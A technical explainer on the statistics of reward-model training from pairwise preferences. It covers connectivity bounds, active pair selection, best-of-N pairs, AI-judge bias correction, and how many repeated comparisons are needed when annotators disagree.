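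A richer model that includes a simpler one can't have higher connectivity, because it contains more functions that might disagree. This makes the linear case a useful quick check. If a dataset has poor connectivity for a linear model, a deeper network that includes that model on the same features won't improve on it.

### From connectivity to accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues then bound the share of test pairs in the right order. The argument has three steps:

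1. A pair stays in the right order if the error in its fitted gap is smaller than its margin, the true gap.
2. The share of pairs with an error of at least t is at most the average squared error divided by t².
3. The average squared error is at most a complexity term divided by connectivity. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as comparisons are added.

For any t, therefore,

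accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least t) − constant × complexity / (t² × connectivity),

and we can use whichever t gives the highest value. This version assumes that the true score is one the model can represent and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is loose. Suppose the true gaps have a spread of 2 and the typical error is 0.2, so the average squared error is 0.04. The best choice of t is about 0.6, and step 2 then guarantees 65% accuracy. If the errors are roughly normal, the actual accuracy is 97%. The complexity term makes the bound looser still, because part of it shrinks only as 1/√n, while the squared error of a linear model shrinks as 1/n.

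Simulations gave some evidence that both quantities matter. Pukdee and colleagues took 16 items, used each one as both prompt and response, and trained small networks on comparisons with known true scores. When they spread the scores out evenly without changing their order, accuracy rose, especially with few comparisons. When they drew the rejected responses almost entirely from the best or the worst items, connectivity fell from about 3.3 to below 0.04, and accuracy was poor. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is to be expected because connectivity measures only the worst case.

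Their results also show how slowly scores can improve with more comparisons. For scores between −1 and 1, the typical error fell from 0.24 with 128 comparisons to 0.10 with 131,072, a factor of about 2.4. If the error had shrunk in proportion to 1/√n, it would have fallen by a factor of 32.

### Four datasets and one test

Pukdee and colleagues also tried the measure on real preference data. For each of four public datasets, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, after relabelling those pairs with a strong existing reward model. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

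| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The same number of comparisons therefore gave accuracies eight percentage points apart. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF put more weight on safety, so a poor match with general instructions may well explain their lower accuracy. SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and it beat both. UltraFeedback came first, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both large margins and high connectivity.

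Four datasets are too few to separate the two effects, and the results do not fit the conclusion neatly. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, but its accuracy was no worse. The datasets also differ in how their labels were produced and how noisy those labels are, which neither column measures.

The connectivity values are hard to interpret. Training and test pairs from the same distribution should give a value of 1, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs scored 0.0009. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with 4,096 rows is very sensitive to sampling error, which could account for much of the shortfall. The values are probably more useful for comparing datasets of the same size than for calculating the accuracy bound.

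If margins of 9 to 11 are read as Bradley–Terry gaps, the better response would win more than 99.98% of the time, which is not believable for human choices. A likely explanation is that 10,000 pairs fall below the threshold for finite weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, and at a spread of 2 a linear model with that many features can fit up to about 11,900 comparisons perfectly. The best-fitting weights may therefore not have been finite, in which case the size of the margins would depend partly on when training stopped.

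### Deep networks

Sun and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is linear. They take the features as given and let a deep network learn any sufficiently smooth function of them. Their theorem bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks in proportion to

n^(−a), where a = (1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + q).

Here β measures how smooth the true preference probabilities are as a function of the features, and α is a second regularity constant. The error in the score gaps shrinks with the square root of this bound, divided by p(1 − p). In the limit, the network therefore recovers the true rewards up to a constant. This result covers datasets with one comparison per response, where the classical theorems about separate scores don't apply.

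However, the rate is useless for estimating how many comparisons are needed. For β = 2 and α = 1, a is 0.29 with 10 features, so halving the bound takes 11 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 features, a is about 0.001, and halving the bound takes more than 10³⁰⁸ times as many.

Reward models learn much faster than that. The theorem allows the reward to curve differently along each of the 4,096 directions, and its rate has to hold for the worst case. The rewards that people's choices imply are presumably much simpler functions of the features, because pre-training has already organised the features around meaning. No one knows in advance how much simpler, and the theorem also treats the features as fixed, although developers usually train them along with the last layer. The direct calculation for a linear model gives a more useful first estimate of the number of comparisons needed, and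 training on growing subsets of a pilot dataset can then show how far off that estimate is.

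## Choosing which pairs to compare

The estimates so far assume that people compare pairs evenly or at random. Choosing the pairs can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In the earlier example of 20 randomly scattered scores, comparing only the two closest responses cut the number needed to order them from over 4 million to about 190,000. But we need a rough idea of the scores before we can tell which pairs are worth comparing.

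### What one comparison is worth

The Fisher information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that raters prefer one response to the other. This falls from 0.25 when preferences split evenly to 0.09 when they split 90 to 10, so at 90 to 10 it takes nearly three times as many comparisons to estimate the gap between the two responses' rewards equally precisely.

Near-ties give the most information per label, but they also need the most labels to establish which response people prefer. If 90% of people prefer one response, the majority of three people will pick it 97% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, it takes 268 people for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Lopsided pairs are easy to label, but they mostly confirm an order we could have guessed.

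Comparisons used to train a reward model must also help estimate feature weights that apply to other responses. The information a comparison gives about a feature's weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature between the two responses, where p is the probability that one is preferred to the other. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and two responses differ only in correctness.

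| Difference in correctness | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

A comparison is most informative at a gap of 2.4, which is a fairly lopsided pair. Near-ties are valuable when the responses differ a lot in ways that cancel out, such as a correct but terse answer against a detailed one with a mistake, because they measure how people trade one quality against the other. Near-ties between almost identical responses provide almost no information about the weights.

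### D-optimal design for a linear reward

With many features, we need a rule that weighs all of them together. For a linear reward, write x for the feature difference of a pair. The information matrix of a set of comparisons is

J = sum over all comparisons of p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

The matrix J is the Σ of the previous section with each comparison weighted by p(1 − p) and without the division by n. Its inverse is approximately the covariance matrix of the fitted weights. A D-optimal design is the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of J, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights.

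In the earlier example, 990 pairs differed by 1 in correctness and 10 differed by 1 in detail, with all responses about equally good. J then has 247.5 and 2.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is their product. One more pair that differs in correctness raises the determinant by 0.1%, and one more that differs in detail raises it by 10%. The D-optimal choice is to compare pairs that differ in detail until there are about as many of them as pairs that differ in correctness.

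For a fixed list of equally good responses, the determinant (after fixing the constant) is proportional to the number of ways to connect all the responses with as few links as possible. That number is 1 for a chain of three responses, 3 for a triangle and 0 for any disconnected graph, so maximising the determinant never yields a disconnected graph if there are enough comparisons to connect all the responses.

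Trying every possible set of pairs is out of the question, but we can build a batch one pair at a time. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + g, where

g = p(1 − p) × xᵀJ⁻¹x.

The second factor is the variance of the fitted gap for that pair. A pair therefore gets a high g if its outcome is uncertain and the data so far say little about its gap. The procedure is:

1. Train the reward model on the comparisons collected so far, and use the inputs to its last layer as features.
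2. Calculate x and the predicted p for every candidate pair.
3. Calculate J from the past comparisons, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse.
4. Pick the pair with the largest g, add its p(1 − p) x xᵀ to J, and recalculate g for the others. Repeat until the batch is full.
5. Collect the labels, retrain and start again.

We can update J within a batch before any labels arrive because the update uses the predicted p, not the labels themselves. Without the update, the batch could easily fill with near-copies of the same pair.

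### What D-optimal selection achieved

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested D-optimal selection on reward models with three hidden layers, trained on embeddings from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To fill each batch faster, they calculated J as if every candidate were in the batch, ranked the candidates by how much the determinant depended on each, and took the highest-ranked ones. One version also included the past comparisons in J.

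They compared the two versions with random choice and five other rules:

- entropy, which picks the pairs with a predicted p closest to 50%;
- maximum difference, which picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap;
- the determinant without the p(1 − p) weights;
- a coreset method, which looks for a small sample that gives nearly the same fit as all the data;
- BatchBALD, which picks the batch whose labels should reduce uncertainty about the model most.

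In each round, every selection rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, drawn from 500 prompts. Strong existing reward models supplied the labels. The tests measured the rank correlation across 500 responses to each prompt, and the reward of the response chosen as the best of the 500.

Both D-optimal versions reached a given accuracy with fewer labels than the other rules, on the harmlessness and helpfulness data alike, and varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues show the savings as learning curves but don't give a percentage. Smaller batches worked better, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent retraining adds little time in this setup. It would take far longer if developers retrained the whole language model each time.

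Comparing responses to different prompts also improved efficiency for most rules and models, and it determines the offsets c(x), which same-prompt comparisons do not determine. But a reward model can score any two responses, whereas people may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good tax answer. The simulated labels also came from one consistent source, so the savings with human annotators could well be smaller.

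### Stopping once a pair is settled

D-optimal selection measures all the weights as precisely as possible, which is more than a ranking needs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, point out that D-optimal selection depends on the width of each gap's confidence interval but not on where the interval lies. If the interval excludes zero, we already know the order, however wide it is.

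Their simpler rule picks the pair with the largest "remaining uncertainty", which is the half-width of the interval minus the size of the estimated gap. Take three candidate pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| C and D | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| E and F | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule that selects the pair with the widest interval selects A and B, although their order is already settled. Uncertainty sampling selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap, which makes it equivalent to the entropy rule. It selects E and F, although their gap is already known quite precisely. Zhao and Jun's rule selects C and D.

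They also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee. It starts with a warm-up sample, then works in rounds, dropping pairs once their order is clear. At the end it collects a fresh label for every comparison from those rounds, because the confidence bound requires pairs chosen without looking at the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it orders every pair in the pool correctly. Apart from constants and logarithms, the main term in the number of comparisons is

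ρ* = smallest value over all allocations of the largest value over all pairs of (variance of the fitted gap) / (true gap)²,

where an allocation is the share of comparisons that each pair receives, and the variance is for one comparison spread over the pairs in those shares. It is the same trade-off as in the formula n ≈ 10.8 / Δ² for two responses, extended to pairs that share features. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method. If no true gap exceeds 3, ρ* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound.

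The saving depends on how much the gaps vary. Suppose there are d pairs, each with its own feature, and every gap is 1 except for one small gap ε. A rule that always picks the pair with the widest interval compares all the pairs about equally often, so it needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons. The remaining-uncertainty rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random choice also spreads comparisons evenly, so it needs about as many as the widest-interval rule.

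If all the gaps in this example were equal, an even spread would be the best allocation, and active selection could save little over random choice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any saving at realistic budgets. Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm on 100 simulated pairs with 15 features. In that setting, the theorem's warm-up alone would take more than 5 million labels at 95% confidence, whereas their practical version used 75.

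Another problem is that when ε is as small as 0.01, about 99% of the comparisons would go to a single near-tie. We can avoid this by setting a tolerance, as for a fixed list, and also dropping a pair once its whole interval lies within that tolerance of zero.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Zhao and Jun's remaining-uncertainty rule led to better predictions of held-out choices than random selection or four other rules, averaged over 50 runs with a linear reward on fixed features. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. When the trained models chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, the results also favoured Zhao and Jun's rule, but some confidence intervals included zero. So a rule that clearly improves pairwise accuracy may improve the reward model's choices only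 slightly in practice.

### When random choice does as well or better

In the test with 100 simulated pairs, 40 pairs had small gaps and differed mainly in one shared direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its comparisons on those 40 and left the other directions almost unmeasured. It settled far fewer pairs than any other rule, including random choice.

Picking near-ties doesn't distinguish pairs on which people are split from pairs on which the model is uncertain, because both can have a predicted p of 50%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) separates the two with a rule called information gain. The rule draws many reward models that fit the data about equally well, then subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If every model predicts 50%, both terms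 are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half the models predict 95% and half predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction is fairly certain, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

Zhou and Biyik tested three rules for choosing pairs, based on information gain, entropy and disagreement between models. They combined each rule with five methods of estimating a network's uncertainty and ran them on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and twirling a pen, with a budget of 60 comparisons per task. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

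*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from choices without a separate reward model. Active selection gave about the same win rate as random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took 20 times as long. It did make training steadier for one weak model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, that model's average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs, because training collapsed in some runs, but barely changed with active selection.

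The result from Oh and colleagues is weaker evidence against D-optimal selection than their title suggests. They tested one rule, which first picked the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap, which are the pairs with the smallest p(1 − p). Their result does show that random pairs freshly drawn from the current policy are a strong baseline that any selection rule should have to beat.

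### Taking the best of N responses

Developers can also change how they generate the pairs. In best-of-N pair construction, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developers pair it with either a random one of the others or the worst. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out how a larger N affects the learned scores.

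It widens the margins. Suppose the rejected response is an independent draw from the same language model. The fitted score of a response is then the logarithm of how much more often it appears among the winners than among all responses. If no single response is very common, the gap between two responses at percentiles F and G is

(N − 1) × ln(F/G).

The score gap between responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles is 0.41 for N = 2, 1.2 for N = 4 and 6.1 for N = 16. The responses are the same in each case, but the larger gap makes an error of a given size in the fitted scores less likely to reverse their order.

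A larger N also concentrates the comparisons on fewer kinds of pair, because nearly every pair contains a response from near the top. Both responses come from the bottom half only if all N do, which happens 25% of the time for N = 2 and 0.0015% of the time for N = 16. A set of 2,048 pairs built with N = 16 would probably not include even one such pair. The connectivity degree therefore falls roughly exponentially in N, and the model has to rank mediocre responses against each other with little or no direct training data.

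When there are few pairs, estimation error is large and wide margins help most, but gaps in coverage matter more as the number of pairs grows. In simulations with known scores, larger N gave higher accuracy on small datasets, but N = 2 was at least as accurate from 8,192 comparisons onwards. At 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

Pukdee and colleagues then trained linear reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with an existing reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Larger datasets narrowed the difference in accuracy between values of N, but smaller N never overtook larger N, although it had in the simulations. They suggest that coverage mattered less here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all responses. Pairing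 the best response with the worst did better than pairing it with a random one on small datasets, and about equally well on large ones.

| | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Judgements, if the judge sees all N at once | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Judgements, if the judge compares two at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

The last row changes the advice. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N responses takes about log₂ N pairwise choices, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes N − 1 choices, because each choice eliminates one response. Large N therefore saves labels only if a person can pick the best of all N at a glance, which is plausible for images but much less so for long answers. If people do make all 30,720 choices, training on only 2,048 of the resulting pairs would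 be wasteful.

If judging all 16 responses costs the same as judging two, N = 16 is cheaper than N = 2 whenever a judgement costs more than about 2.7 times as much as generating a response. Human labels nearly always cost more than that. N = 2 is better when an AI judge is cheap and generation is expensive.

The same formula can also guide the choice of which model or filter supplies the responses. The gap between two responses grows with the share of responses that fall between them in quality, so the supply should include many that fall between the kinds we most need to tell apart. For PKU-SafeRLHF, where the task is to separate harmful from acceptable answers, accuracy rose when the developers drew more responses from around the 15th percentile of quality and fell when they drew more from around the 85th.

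### Active selection with a biased AI judge

AI judges make labels cheap, but active selection can magnify the judges' biases. Suppose people don't care about detail, and an AI judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. The more detailed response is longer in half the candidate pairs and shorter in the other half. With random pairs, it wins 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second, so the reward model correctly gives detail a weight of zero.

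If a selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from the first half, the more detailed response wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. Detail then gets a weight of ln(56/44), or 0.24, and collecting more labels in the same way won't remove that weight. Checking the judge against people on random pairs beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the errors cancel on random pairs.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, deal with this by fitting the judge's bias together with the reward, using some human labels to tell them apart. They then choose pairs by the information that is left over:

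information about the reward − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where D is the information about the bias and C measures how far the two overlap. In the example, the information per comparison is 0.25 for detail and 0.25 for the bias. With the 80–20 mix, C is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15, which leaves 0.25 − 0.15² / 0.25 = 0.16. An even mix has no overlap and keeps the full 0.25. If the more detailed response were always the longer one, the judge's labels would leave nothing. The full method also gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour.

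Du and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes with 17 AI judges, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. In the table, regret measures how far the policy implied by the fitted reward is from the policy implied by a reference fitted to human choices.

| Rule for choosing the judge's comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
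| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Adding labels chosen by entropy made the model worse than adding none. D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection, and adjusting for bias cut regret by a further 19% and did better in 12 of 15 random splits. But the differences in accuracy are tiny, and the reward model had only two features per judge, so the selection rules may rank differently on a full-sized reward model.

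All four selection rules in the table also used the same fitting method, which corrects for bias, so the result for D-optimal selection doesn't show that it is safe to train on an AI judge's raw labels. The correction depended on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels. In a simulation with too little of this data, the adjusted rule did worse than a similar rule without the adjustment.

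### A workable order of steps

Selection rules rely on the current model's predictions, and those are poor at the start. A model that fits all its training pairs tends to predict probabilities near 0 or 1, which makes p(1 − p) meaningless. It is therefore safer to secure coverage first and then spend the rest of the budget on informative pairs:

1. Set aside a random sample of pairs for testing, and never add to it by active selection. Accuracy on selected pairs is misleading, because a rule that favours near-ties also lowers the accuracy that any model can reach on them.
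2. Spend about half the budget on random pairs, spread over all the kinds of prompt and response that the reward model will have to score. For a fixed list, give every response several opponents. If labels are scarce and the judge can view many responses at once, build some of these pairs with a larger N.
3. Look for feature differences that are rare in the training pairs but common in the intended use, and fill those gaps before going further.
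4. Fit the model with a penalty and spend the rest in small batches, choosing pairs by g. Leave out pairs whose order is settled or whose gap is certainly too small to matter.
5. Keep about a fifth of each batch random. If a model trained on random pairs alone does as well on the test sample as one trained on the same number of mixed pairs, stop selecting.
6. If an AI judge supplies the labels, have people label a random part of every selected batch too, and refit the correction for bias on those pairs.

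The half and the fifth are rules of thumb. A larger random share is sensible when the features come from a model untested on similar prompts, and a smaller one when a pilot has already shown that selection clearly helps.

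## Deciding how often to repeat a comparison when people disagree

The budgets so far treat every choice between A and B as a draw with the same probability, so a 60–40 split is noise around one true gap. But that split can arise because each person wavers, choosing A 60% of the time, or because 60% of people always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. Repeating the comparison averages out each person's wavering but doesn't remove lasting differences between people.

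### Telling the two apart

One label per person can't separate the two cases, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Two different people disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time in both. Asking the same person twice does separate them, because a waverer changes their answer 48% of the time and a person with a fixed preference never does. In general, if p is a person's chance of choosing A,

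disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = 2 × variance of p across people.

A forced choice can also hide indifference. If nobody has a preference, people still split 50–50, and only a "tie" option reveals why.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes the lasting differences look larger than they are, so it is better to wait a few days before asking again.

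Measuring this for a single pair takes many labels. Under a guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues, classifying one pair with 95% confidence would take about 3,800 people answering twice, plus 15,000 single labels, when its lasting disagreement (on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.2 away from the threshold. Pooling over many pairs takes far fewer labels. With 500 repeated judgements, the average rate at which people contradict themselves has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

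Lasting differences between annotators also affect how many to hire. Suppose p varies across people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If ten annotators supply all the labels for a pair, the measured win rate will typically be off by about 6 points, no matter how often each one answers. With 500 annotators, it will typically be off by about 1 point.

### How much annotators agree

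In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices 68% of the time. We would see the same rate if everyone picked their usual favourite with probability 0.8 each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured agreement between people using MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, although some of these disagreements involved ties. On the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, the figure was 8.5%.

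These reversals may not mean that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four annotators share the same preferences, each independently picks the favourite with probability 0.8, and none chooses a tie, then when the annotators within each pair agree, the two pairs will name opposite winners 11% of the time. Without repeated judgements by the same people, we can't tell how much of the 9.2% reflects lasting disagreement.

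Switching from expert to crowd labels didn't change the ranking of the six language models in MultiPref. Jha calculates that this was partly luck, because the switch typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. With the same shifts, at least one model would change places 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six and 86% of the time on a leaderboard of ten.

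Even a single person's inconsistency may not average out completely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, people gave scores more than 30 points apart to 17% of prompt pairs that meant the same thing. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent annotators' errors do tend in one direction, collecting more of their labels won't correct the bias.

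### When more people confirm the wrong answer

Suppose 30% of people prefer A to B by 4 units and 70% prefer B to A by 1 unit, measured in Bradley–Terry scores fitted to each person's own choices. A's average advantage over B is then 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5.

The first group chooses A 98.2% of the time and the second group 26.9%. A therefore wins 0.3 × 98.2% + 0.7 × 26.9% = 48.3% of comparisons, and the fitted scores put B ahead by 0.07. By the earlier calculation for two responses, about 2,300 people are enough to rank B first 95% of the time, and asking more people raises that percentage.

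This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 4 units moves a person's choices 48 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference of 1 unit moves them 23 points. So a preference four times as strong counts only about twice as much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive the same effect for linear reward models. When feature differences follow a normal distribution, the standard fit weights each person's preferences by that person's average p(1 − p), so people with strong preferences count for less. They also prove that the majority choice in each pair agrees with average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Their estimator relies on this result and minimises the number of misordered choices instead of the usual loss. With simulated users modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with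 the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The estimator would still rank B first in the example above, where the preferences are far from symmetric.

### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that no method can, in general, recover average utility from preference labels if each person makes only one comparison.

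Their argument uses a population like this one. There are many responses, one of which is S. For 17% of people, S is worth 4 and every other response 0. For the other 83%, S is worth 0 and every other response 0.4. Each label is then a fair coin toss, whichever two responses are compared, so the data can't reveal which response is S. Yet S has an average utility of 0.68, while each of the others has only 0.33.

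If β is the largest utility anyone assigns and the smallest is 0, no method can guarantee a response whose average utility is closer to the best one's than a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.07 for β = 4. If the logistic curve were a straight line, this factor would be 1, because the share of votes would then reveal the average gap.

Letting each person make several comparisons doesn't help by itself, because the standard fit ignores which labels came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the fit still can't do better than this factor. With many repeats from each person, however, we could fit each person's scores separately and then average them across people.

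### How many repeats each person needs

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out the smallest number of repeats that makes this possible. They consider a ranking of AI models:

1. Draw a person and one of that person's tasks at random.
2. Draw two models, and have the person compare them on that task d times.
3. Estimate the person's utility gap from the d answers.
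4. Average the estimates over many people and tasks, and rank the models.

Utilities can vary between people and between tasks in any way, as long as no gap exceeds a known limit β. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The aim is to find the smallest d that gives the right ranking when there are enough people and tasks.

Real data usually fall far short of this design. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and those votes may not include any repeats of the same comparison.

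#### Why simple averaging needs so many

The obvious estimate of each person's gap is the maximum-likelihood one, which is ln(W / (d − W)) if A wins W of the d comparisons. We limit it to between −β and β because we know that no true gap is outside that range.

The cap biases the estimate downward when someone's true gap is exactly β, because random errors can lower the estimate but can't raise it. With β = 4, the average estimate for such a person is about 0.21 too low after 100 repeats and 0.03 too low after 10,000. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and averaging over more people doesn't reduce it. To keep it below Δ in the worst case, d must be of order 1/Δ².

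#### Corrected estimates

One correction replaces the logarithms with sums of fractions:

estimate = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

where a sum with no terms counts as 0. This has no cap, and it stays finite even when A wins every time. Its expected value is

(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + … + (p^d − q^d)/d,

where p is the person's chance of choosing A and q = 1 − p. If this series went on forever, it would equal the true gap, ln(p/q). The bias is therefore just the missing terms, and these shrink exponentially as d grows, so d only has to be of order log(1/Δ). A second correction keeps the capped estimates but replaces each of the d + 1 possible values with one chosen to make the bias small for every true gap. It also needs only order log(1/Δ) repeats.

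The table shows the capped and corrected estimates for the earlier example, where A's true average advantage is 0.5, assuming an unlimited number of people.

| Repeats per person | Capped estimate, averaged | Corrected with fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Both methods rank B first with three repeats and A first with five. Simple averaging is more accurate at ten repeats, partly because the cap happens to equal the first group's true preference. By 100 repeats, the correction is more accurate, and its advantage matters most when Δ is small.

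The table also shows that a logarithmic number of repeats can still be large. Each further repeat multiplies the bound on the correction's bias by about 0.98 when preferences can reach 4 units, compared with 0.73 when they can't exceed 1 unit. Strong preferences are hard to measure because the person almost never chooses the response they like less.

#### The matching lower bound

No method can do better than order log(1/Δ). With one answer per person, we learn only the average of p. The 30–70 population then gives the same answers as one in which everybody chooses A 48.3% of the time, although the average gap is 0.5 in the first and −0.07 in the second. Asking each person twice distinguishes the two populations, because 34% of people choose A both times in the first and 23% do in the second.

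But two answers give only the averages of p and p², and other pairs of populations match on both. The chance of any set of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so d answers can't distinguish two populations with the same averages of p, p², … , p^d. The gap ln(p/q) isn't a polynomial, so its average can still differ between them, even in sign. Aiyer and Shao construct such pairs and show that the largest possible difference shrinks no faster than exponentially in d. To rule out a wrong ranking when the gap is Δ, d must therefore be at least of order log(1/Δ).

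#### A method with few repeats on average

The number of repeats can be much smaller on average if it varies at random between people. The method uses the fact that p^k is the chance that A wins the first k comparisons:

1. Draw a number K from a distribution in which each larger number is less likely by a constant factor, with a maximum of d.
2. Ask the person K times.
3. For each k up to K, add 1/k if A won all of the first k comparisons, subtract 1/k if B won them all, and otherwise add nothing. Divide each term by the chance that K is at least k.

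The division makes up for the people who were not asked k times, so the expected value is the same as for the correction with fractions. The maximum d must still be of order log(1/Δ), but the average number of questions stays constant as Δ shrinks. We can also stop asking a person as soon as they change their answer, because all later terms are zero.

In simulations with five models, Aiyer and Shao varied Δ from 0.06 to 0.002. This method used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average. They also built test populations from Arena votes. Simple averaging needed many more repeats on the harder populations, while the other three methods were hardly affected.

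The constant depends on how strong preferences can be. To control the variance without capping K, the chance of asking again must be at least as large as the most extreme p. K then averages about 4 if gaps can't exceed 1 unit, and about 56 if they can reach 4.

A person asked to compare the same two texts five times in a row won't give five independent answers. If an annotator's answers to different comparisons depend on the same few tastes, a model with separate weights for each annotator could use those comparisons instead of exact repeats. The theorems don't cover this case, because they don't assume that a person's preferences on one task are related to their preferences on another.

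### Other targets than average utility

Average utility isn't the only sensible target. It requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and these models infer strength from how consistently each person chooses. They therefore treat someone who always picks the shorter answer as having a strong preference, even if that person hardly cares.

Counting each person once avoids this. In the 30–70 example, 70% of people prefer B, so B wins. But the option most people prefer can still lose most comparisons. If 55% of people prefer A by 0.1 units and 45% prefer B by 4, A wins only 30% of comparisons. Finding which option most people prefer can therefore require repeats too.

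A Borda ranking orders responses by the share of their comparisons they win. Gölz and colleagues note that the standard Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order when both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. One label per person is enough to estimate this ranking, and the earlier budgets apply, with p as the share of all choices that go to A. The drawback is that the order of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the set.

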